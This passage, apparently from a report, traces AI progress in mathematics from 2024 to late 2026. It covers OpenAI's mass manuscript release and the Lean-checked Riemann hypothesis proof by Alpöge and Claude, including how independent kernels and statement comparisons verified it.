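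A model that reasons in ordinary language doesn't need a translation, and it can use any mathematics that people have written about, including subjects missing from Mathlib. But a kernel can't check its work. Developers can compare its final answers with known ones, or have a person or another model grade the argument, though graders make mistakes. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. Once such a model has found an argument, it can also write a Lean version, which a kernel can check reliably.

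AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, writes programs instead of proofs. Suppose the goal is to place as many points as possible on a grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. A language model writes Python programs that produce arrangements, a scoring program counts the points in each valid one, and AlphaEvolve varies and combines the best programs to make new ones. A score proves that an arrangement of that size exists, but not that it is the largest possible.

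Between January and May 2025, Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but the team took a day or two for each, often without expertise in the field.

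People still had to notice what AlphaEvolve had found. In October 2025 five mathematicians used it to look for large values of a quantity connected with shuffling cards, and it returned about 50 lines of Python. Jordan Ellenberg realized that the program could be reduced to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group then found that the shufflings involved formed a high-dimensional cube, a structure they had not asked AlphaEvolve to look for and that it had not identified.

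### Competition problems and first research results

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems that require full proofs. In 2024 the program AlphaProof solved three of them and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Their solutions, marked by the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems.

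In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. They wrote their solutions in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, according to Scientific American. Former medalists graded its answers, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes a statement in which DeepMind says it trained its model on theorem-proving data and gave it sample solutions and general hints.

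Olympiad problems have known solutions that take a few pages, so gold medals showed little about whether models could do research. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, tried ChatGPT on a question open since 1983. Yurii Nesterov had designed a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, in which each step depends on earlier ones, and nobody had proved that it always settles at the minimum instead of overshooting forever. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs with useful beginnings. He checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simpler version after about twelve hours of work over three days, and the full proof took a few more days. Ryu did by hand the checking that a proof assistant's kernel does automatically, and the model could not have found the proof without it.

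That same month, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. He later deleted the post after a backlash (eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of Erdős's problems, had pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print (Mentat's *The redemption proof*). By January 2026, models had made some progress of their own on the problems. Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reports that mathematicians found some cases in which AI systems had worked autonomously and others in which they had identified earlier research.

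The First Proof challenge of February 2026 used ten problems from eleven mathematicians' unpublished work to rule out literature search, and gave entrants a week to solve them. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten, and its chief scientist first claimed six solutions and then at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Quanta Magazine reports that entrants together solved more than half the problems, with varying amounts of human help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that only expert review could establish whether such proofs were correct. The organizers had already solved the problems, so entrants knew that each one had a proof of manageable length.

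### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The conjecture concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid can have many pairs of points at distance 1 if its spacing is chosen well. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65: eight from steps of 1 and 8, and eight from steps of 4 and 7. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8*n* pairs among *n* points, since counting from every point counts each pair twice. Larger grids can use numbers with more such sums, so the count per point keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.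 Erdős conjectured that the count could not grow much faster for any arrangement of points.

The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows roughly like *n*<sup>1.014</sup>. The improvement is small, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture. PixelMind AI explains that the model replaced the number system behind the grid with richer ones from algebraic number theory, a field that few people connect with this kind of geometry.

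People posed the question, and nine mathematicians, including Bloom, verified the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the same standard, and Daniel Litt called it the only interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes both.

The Jacobian conjecture result followed in July, with the map that Levent Alpöge announced. In this case a person had directed Claude Fable toward the problem, and other people verified the map the same day. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it.

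### From ten results to Navier–Stokes

On August 1 OpenAI released ten results from an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts together with the model, which then formalized each argument in Lean. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the price of each problem and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many attempts had failed. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2 percent.

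Experts then had to work out what the proofs contained. Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complained that one paper covered routine preparation at length and introduced its most important step deep in the text without comment. Yuen had a Lean proof of the result but said it gave him no understanding. Other critics complained that OpenAI had not credited earlier work. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* argues that part of another manuscript closely follows a 2016 paper that OpenAI did not cite. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported similar complaints.

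By September an amateur could get a new theorem from a model on sale to the public. Ioannis Tsiokos, a software developer in Athens, prompted GPT-6 Astra to find a shape that fills space with copies of itself, but only in patterns that never repeat. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the copies can fit together only by forming larger versions of the same shape, which form still larger versions, and so on without end. If the pattern repeated after some shift, the larger shapes would all repeat after the same shift. But some of them are bigger than the shift, so they would overlap their own shifted copies, which is impossible.

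The discovery did not require a specialist, and Tsiokos said he understood the intuitive geometric argument but not the mathematics of the proof. Explaining the proof took a specialist in tilings, Chaim Goodman-Strauss, who reduced the 61-page AI-written paper to eight pages. He wrote that neither the original nor its formalization was in a form other people could readily use.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on September 8. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI started on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It ran about 10,000 agents, which cost millions of dollars.

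OpenAI's staff chose the target and supplied the computing power, and they may have had outside help with the idea. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related questions, asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned about from their work. The answer affects how to judge the model as well as how to assign credit, because knowing which approach is promising removes much of the search.

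### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is the best available evidence on how often such a model succeeds, because the company disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyzed the release four days later. The table combines its figures with Xena's counts of Lean code and the withdrawal counts from Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

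| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 | 9.3% of problems given |
| Full solutions, by OpenAI's account | about 234 | 5.9% of problems given |
| Solutions of special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% of problems given |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of the 372 results |
| Manuscripts | 722 | about two per result |
| Manuscripts with some Lean code | about 325 | 45% of manuscripts |
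| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 | 0.4% of manuscripts |

The success rate is therefore about 9 percent, or 6 percent if only full solutions count. This is the share of problems on one list for which one procedure, with limited computing per problem, produced something OpenAI considered worth releasing. A different list would give a different rate. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent, and the August rumor implies 2 percent. Without the lists, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

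The rate also doesn't show what share of all open problems the model could solve. People had picked the 4,000, perhaps because they were famous or neatly stated, and longer runs might have solved more of them. Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had revealed nothing about its failure rate, training or procedure. The figure of 4,000 does give a rough failure rate, but Marcus was right about the rest. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so it is hard to learn how the successes differed from the roughly 3,600 failures.

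The average result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them raises the cost per success about elevenfold, to between $1,100 and $11,000. Even the higher figure is far less than the millions spent on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's most striking result did not follow the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

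That exception is a theorem about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero still in question has real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a region whose width shrinks toward zero. The new bound means the standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most about *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. For *x* = 10<sup>80</sup>, the estimate is about 5 × 10<sup>77</sup> and the error is at most around 10<sup>70</sup>.

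The Lean code for this theorem is easy to interpret because its statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. But a theorem that comes with Lean code does not always have a formal proof. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38, or one in eight, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the paper.

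None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. A single sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, some for gaps in proofs and others for smaller faults. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find further errors. The three withdrawals came after one day, so they are only a minimum count of the faulty papers. The papers also depend on one another. For instance, the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the release.

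### Search, persistence and new ideas

Language models first solved problems whose answers were easy to score. AlphaEvolve improved numerical records, and graders could compare Olympiad answers with reference solutions. Among research problems, obscure questions came early because few people had worked on them. In Quanta Magazine, Tao described the models as good at searching long lists for easy problems, and spoke of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Several of the best-known results up to September 2026 were single objects, such as the Jacobian map and the space-filling tile. A search for an object can succeed by luck, whereas a proof of a general statement has to cover every case. That pattern had weakened by October, since about four fifths of OpenAI's 372 results were not counterexamples.

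Literature search explains the false start of October 2025 and some of the Erdős problems solved soon afterward. It also helps with real discoveries, because a model trained on most of mathematics can combine results from more fields than any one person knows. The complaint about the uncited 2016 paper shows how hard it is to separate search from discovery, since a proof may be new as a whole even when its main step comes from someone else's work.

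Persistence probably accounts for more. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after OpenAI's August release, older models already available in ordinary chat windows proved one of the same theorems once people asked them to. Nobody had asked them before. People are more willing to keep trying when they know an answer exists, so the comparison makes the older models look somewhat better than they are. Still, it suggests that part of the sudden progress of 2026 came from working through a backlog of easier problems, which will eventually run out.

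Some proofs did contain new ideas. The unit distance construction used tools that specialists had not thought to try. The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was stranger. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is infeasible to compute even a slightly better approximation than known methods give. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, describes a "completely new bizarre code" at the center of the proof, built by a complicated recursive construction. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it.

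Most of the other manuscripts had no such reader yet. The day after the release, Aaronson thought people had understood hardly any of the proofs, including those Lean had certified. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians to need months to tell important new ideas from recombinations of existing techniques.

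## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machines before people understood it

Six weeks after OpenAI's model narrowed down where the zeros of the zeta function can lie, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain from beginning to end. For a number *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

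Leonhard Euler found that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − 1/*p*<sup>*s*</sup>) for every prime *p* gives the same value as the zeta function, so the function contains information about the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied where it equals zero. It has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that the real part is always 1/2.

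Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes below *x*. If the zero has real part *a*, its wave grows roughly like *x*<sup>*a*</sup>. Every zero to the left of 1/2 has a counterpart equally far to the right, so the waves are smallest if every zero has real part 1/2. For *x* = 10<sup>80</sup>, the hypothesis limits the error in the standard estimate to less than 10<sup>41</sup>, compared with around 10<sup>70</sup> under OpenAI's October theorem.

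In August 2026 Claude had made progress only on a related problem (Howlett, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). On November 20 Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

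### Who supplied which ideas

*Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes a passage of the note in which Alpöge recalls that as a student he secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and tried to learn every tool that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of the rest. The note's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result related to a method of Sergei Stepanov, to November 16, when Alpöge and Claude reached the generalized hypothesis.

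Stepanov's method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns how many solutions an equation has in arithmetic modulo a prime. It relies on *multiplicity*, the number of times a polynomial has the same zero. For example, (*x* − 3)<sup>2</sup> has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 whose zeros all have multiplicity 10 can have at most 10 different zeros. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial of low degree that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution.

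Multiplicity is easy to detect in a polynomial because the derivative is also zero at a repeated zero. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so this method does not carry over directly to ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity by chaining together many *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

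Alpöge writes that he had been trying to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and found the right setting for it. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He describes the length of the chain as one of tens of such contributions from Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reads the note as crediting Claude with the idea of using a chain at all. The passage that Mowshowitz reprints says only that the simplified version "led us" to examine chains, so it doesn't settle who thought of them first.

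This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that it is unclear how much of Alpöge's success with AI comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge used an internal model. Even so, the work differed greatly from OpenAI's October procedure of one prompt per problem, because an expert chose the target, supplied a starting idea and guided the model for weeks.

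### How the argument runs

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the proof into three parts.

1. Take a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to *x*, and subtract its expected value. The proof shows that for arbitrarily large *Y*, the result never rises much above √*x* while *x* runs from *Y* to *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>. If *Y* is 10,000, for example, that range ends at a million.
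2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually break this limit, so no such zero exists.
3. By symmetry, a zero with real part less than 1/2 would have a partner with real part greater than 1/2. Every nontrivial zero therefore has real part exactly 1/2.

Nearly all the difficulty is in part 1, which uses the theta lifts and much of modern number theory. The other two parts use well-understood methods, and Lean has also checked them separately, with the limit from part 1 as an assumption.

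### Does the formal statement say what is meant?

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that people should ask four questions about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The Riemann proof was an unusually large test of this procedure.

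Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem failed to exclude zero, and someone could make a similar mistake with the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Without the exception for negative even numbers, *s* = −2 would be a counterexample. The exception for 1 is a precaution, because the zeta function is undefined there but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one.

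A faulty definition of the zeta function would have been a worse mistake, because a function with no zeros satisfies the hypothesis automatically. The Lean and Mathlib communities could rule this out quickly because Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing statement and definitions, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions come from Alpöge's release, so the generalized hypothesis had to be checked separately. Two of these statements contain a strict inequality that excludes zeros with real part 0. Without it, they would be false. For example, keeping only the odd numbers in the sum for ζ(*s*) gives the *L*-function (1 − 1/2<sup>*s*</sup>)ζ(*s*), whose first factor is zero at *s* = 0 and at infinitely many other points with real part 0. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized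 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to an explanation of why all five main theorems have their intended meaning.

### Does the code compile?

Code that does not compile proves nothing, because a file may be missing or a step may fail. Buzzard had declined to vouch for Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem until he had seen it compile. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error on the day of the announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains the results and data that others can download to repeat the checks.

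By the following day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained identical proof data. Maier describes one build in a *sandbox*, an environment that kept the code from reaching the network or the rest of the machine. Repeating the compilation required unusual resources. It took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* ("Riemann proof code cut by 99.5 percent, with only 76,000 lines left").

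### Does it prove that statement?

A theorem named "Riemann hypothesis" might not prove the Riemann hypothesis. For example, the code could redefine the zeta function somewhere in its 17 million lines, or add the conclusion as an axiom. It would still compile, and a reader who looked only at the last few lines might not notice.

Volunteers guarded against this with a separate *challenge* file, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. A program called Comparator checks that the theorem in the proof matches the one in the challenge, including the definitions it relies on. A second program repeated the comparison independently. In both checks, the statement Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's.

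Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files used in the proof matched the official ones byte for byte. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the Riemann hypothesis had not been added as an axiom. The standard axioms allow a proof to treat logically equivalent statements as equal, to choose an element from any nonempty collection, and to treat a group of equivalent objects as a single object.

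### Is the proof valid?

A *soundness bug* in a kernel lets it accept a false statement. De Moura published accounts of such bugs in Lean's kernel on August 1 and 24, 2026. According to Breitner, people also found bugs in other Lean checkers and other proof assistants that summer. The bugs were programming mistakes, and nobody had found a contradiction in Lean's underlying logic.

The usual defense is to run several checkers written by different people, preferably in different programming languages, so that a false proof would have to exploit a separate weakness in each. Sutherland's results from November 20 include four checkers.

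| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Official checker | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Independent checker written in Rust | Accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Independent checker that its author is still verifying | Accepted all modules, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
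| con-leche | Checker with a formal proof of consistency | Accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads |

The nanoda and con-leche runs read an exported file of about 62 gigabytes that contains the proof as plain data. The file has no code to execute, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checks. Sutherland used Claude Code, an Anthropic program, to run the checks. That would be a serious conflict of interest if Claude had judged the proof, but the checkers did that, and other people got the same results.

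All these checkers implement the same logic, so their agreement cannot reveal a flaw in that logic. Con-leche addresses this problem with a consistency proof, which shows how to interpret everything con-leche accepts as a true statement about sets. Since 0 = 1 is false for sets too, con-leche can never accept a proof of it unless set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is contradictory.

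Claude wrote both con-leche and its consistency proof, under close supervision by Breitner. Lean's own kernel checked the consistency proof, so confidence in con-leche rests partly on the program it is meant to double-check. This circularity is less serious than it sounds, because it would hide an error in the Riemann proof only if a kernel bug had let through a faulty consistency proof and con-leche also had a flaw that the Riemann proof happened to trigger.

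A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also make it give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Lean began shipping with both verified checkers about five weeks before Alpöge's announcement. The versions that came with Lean could not process one type of definition in the Riemann proof, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche.

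The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on November 21, while some of the slower checks were still running. Maier reports that one of these was a complete Comparator run, which Buzzard had been waiting for. The certification was well supported, since several kernels had already accepted the proof and two programs had confirmed its statement. Soon afterward, a complete Comparator run on a much shorter proof of the same five theorems removed the remaining reason to wait.

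### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the proof, "likely immediately". Volunteers first tried to shorten it by deleting code that the main theorems never used. According to Jay, this removed at most about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Only 6.6 percent of the code contained the final argument, but much of the rest supplied established mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

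Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, and several colleagues instead rewrote the proof with Claude's help. On November 25, they released a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact edition of about 76,000. Both editions prove the same five theorems. The compact edition is less than half a percent as long as the original and about one fifteenth as long as the part that contained the final argument. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build it in one or two hours, which lets far more people check it themselves.

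Rubinstein and colleagues finished checking the compact edition the next day. Comparator confirmed the statements in five hours, and six kernels accepted the proof.

The original prose version, which Alpöge had drafted with Claude but not published, was more than 250,000 pages long. Jay calculates that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages at the same number of lines per page. This is only a rough guide, because Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to save lines, and a human reader may need much more explanation. Still, a group of specialists could study 1,300 pages.

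### Explanation, acceptance and the prize

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been reading the draft for months. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems with it, and Mowshowitz says Masullo considers it far from ready. Mathematicians could trust Alpöge's much longer proof sooner because a machine had checked it, so they did not have to follow it themselves.

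Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed, seeing no reason to withhold a proof that others could now study, and wrote that work on the Riemann hypothesis could begin. Both were responding to the lack of an explanation, since number theorists cannot learn from a certificate of correctness which ideas made the proof possible or where else those ideas might work.

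Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on November 25 that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, had not yet recognized the proof.

Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids was already readable, and one about the Navier–Stokes equations was readable but needed more work. The Riemann proof came last, and Tao expected it to take some time to digest, but he thought it would help that mathematicians could ask Alpöge about it.

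The most detailed readable account by late November was a draft that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems. It covers only the zeta function, and grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves using published theorems, and an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. The hardest mathematics is in proving the upper bound, which the draft reduces to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms. It does not fully prove any of these assumptions.

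AI-written prose alongside certified code will not be enough to fill in those thirteen proofs. In a paper Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. A Lean certificate applies only to the formal proof, so mathematicians will have to check a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis separately.

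## Steps or gradual change: the mathematical cases compared

The four color theorem was formally checked after 29 years and the Riemann hypothesis after a day, but these figures measure different things, so they don't show that automation progressed slowly for decades and then jumped. Many of the dates in the six cases also measure different things. In the table, "ordinary use" again means routine use by researchers who did not build the tool.

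| Case | Task automated | First demonstration | Ordinary use | Human work left | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four color theorem | Calculation, by testing configurations | 1965, Dürre's program | Mid-1970s for map-coloring specialists; never for most mathematicians | Method, programs and, in 1976, the discharging | Referees and relatives, then independent programs, then Coq |
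| Computer algebra and search | Calculation with formulas; search through finite cases | 1953 for derivatives, 1961 for integrals | Mid-1980s to mid-1990s at the earliest | Choosing the problem, setting it up, interpreting the answer | The user, a short certificate or a separate checking program |
| Kepler conjecture | Calculation, then checking | 1998 for the proof, 2014 for the formal proof | Not at this scale | The argument, and about twenty work-years of formalization | Twelve referees, who could not finish; then HOL Light and Isabelle |
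| Proof assistants and libraries | Checking; in 2026 also writing formal proofs | 1967, Automath | Not yet, though some mathematicians now check their own papers | Statements, definitions and the design of libraries | Kernels for proofs, maintainers for definitions |
| Language models | Finding an argument | 2024 for contest problems, 2025–26 for research | Spreading during 2026 | Choosing problems, crediting earlier work, explaining | Graders and experts, and Lean for some results |
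| Riemann hypothesis | Finding an argument and writing it as formal code | November 2026 | Too early to say | Target, starting idea, guidance and explanation | Several kernels, and programs that compared the statements |

### Slow adoption, one task at a time

The older cases fit gradual change well. Computer algebra systems took thirty years or more to go from the first demonstrations to use by most mathematicians. Proof assistants are almost sixty years old, and most mathematicians still don't use them. General provers such as EQP never spread beyond a few similar problems in algebra.

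Ord's August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* describes a longer history of the same kind. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, and machines took over all of it during the twentieth century. Over the last forty years, software such as Mathematica and Maple has taken over most work with formulas, and mathematicians mostly welcomed the change or didn't remark on it. Ord sees the automation of proof as another such phase. After each earlier phase, mathematicians had more time for the work that remained.

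The delays had different causes. Computer algebra had to wait until mathematicians had their own computers. Formal proof took too much labor, and the general provers suited very few problems. A language model avoids most of these obstacles, because anyone with a subscription can use one and describe the problem in ordinary words. The long delays in the past are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be long. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) still expect the profession to change more slowly than AI, but for other reasons: high costs, restricted access and institutional inertia.

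A language model also doesn't stay within one task. *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026) describes how mathematicians first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography, rephrase a paragraph or proofread a calculation, later to do the calculation, and then to work out which calculation to do. Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares this to doping in sport and says it became a major issue within a few months. The tasks were still automated one after another, as the gradual reading predicts, but a single tool took over all of them far faster than any earlier tool had taken over one.

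### From contest problems to Millennium problems

AlphaProof was solving high-school competition problems in July 2024, and OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The two events are 26 months apart, within the three-year limit for a milestone.

People close to the subject experienced the change as sudden. Kevin Buzzard, introducing Taylor's account of mathematicians checking their own papers, wrote that he probably would not have believed it in 2024. Tristan Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) starts from that phrase and asks whether AI might "solve" mathematics the way many people say it solved chess. The comparison also fits gradual change, because chess programs had been getting steadily stronger for decades before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

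In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) describes a change from an era of "proof scarcity" to one of "proof abundance". Tao attributes this change to three features of proofs: they are unusually easy to check objectively, exist entirely in digital form and come with a large, high-quality literature to learn from. AI companies therefore worked on mathematical problems before tasks that lack one of these features. On this account, proof finding advanced so quickly partly because companies invested heavily in it, and there was no reason for other parts of mathematics to advance as fast.

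### How much depends on the measure

Judging progress by famous theorems makes it look more sudden than it is, because a theorem is either proved or it isn't. Suppose a model makes 1,000 independent attempts at a problem and a reliable checker finds any that work. If each attempt has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, the model has about a 1 percent chance of solving the problem. If three later models raise the chance per attempt to one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100, the chance of a solution rises to about 10 percent, then 63 percent, then almost 100 percent. The chance per attempt rises tenfold with each model, but someone who only hears about solved problems will notice nothing for a while and then see a breakthrough.

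The jump also looks larger than it was because OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's October release, with a success rate of about 9 percent, better shows how a model does on a typical open problem. Tao notes in the same slides that most frontier problems remain unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure".

The change looks even smaller when measured over a mathematician's working week. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who does mathematical research, estimates a productivity gain of around 50 percent, even though AI can often do in a few minutes what used to take hours. Mathematicians also have to think of theorems, write them up and reorganize the result to make it clear, and AI is still bad at some of this. AI would produce a 50 percent gain if it made about a third of the work instantaneous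 and left the rest unchanged. Dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome in a plane ten times faster but still having to get to the airport and wait to board.

This is one person's guess about their own work, and dynomight suspects that it understates what is possible, because it assumes people will keep working the old way with some parts automated. If batteries cost a hundredth of what they do now, people would redesign the energy system around them. Mathematicians may similarly find new ways of working that make better use of proofs that take little effort to produce. But as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, how fast a person can understand it will limit the pace to some extent.

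Dynomight's record of how useful AI felt also has several stages, even though the writer was astonished at the pace. Language models were "toys" in 2024 and "interesting toys" in the summer of 2025. That autumn they went from sometimes useful to useful for a lot, and the entry for early 2026 is "holy god".

The step in proof finding is still real. The illustration with 1,000 attempts shows why steady improvement can look like a jump, but the improvement was also fast, going from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 28 months. The step is in only one task, though, and measures that cover all of a mathematician's work show a much smaller change so far.

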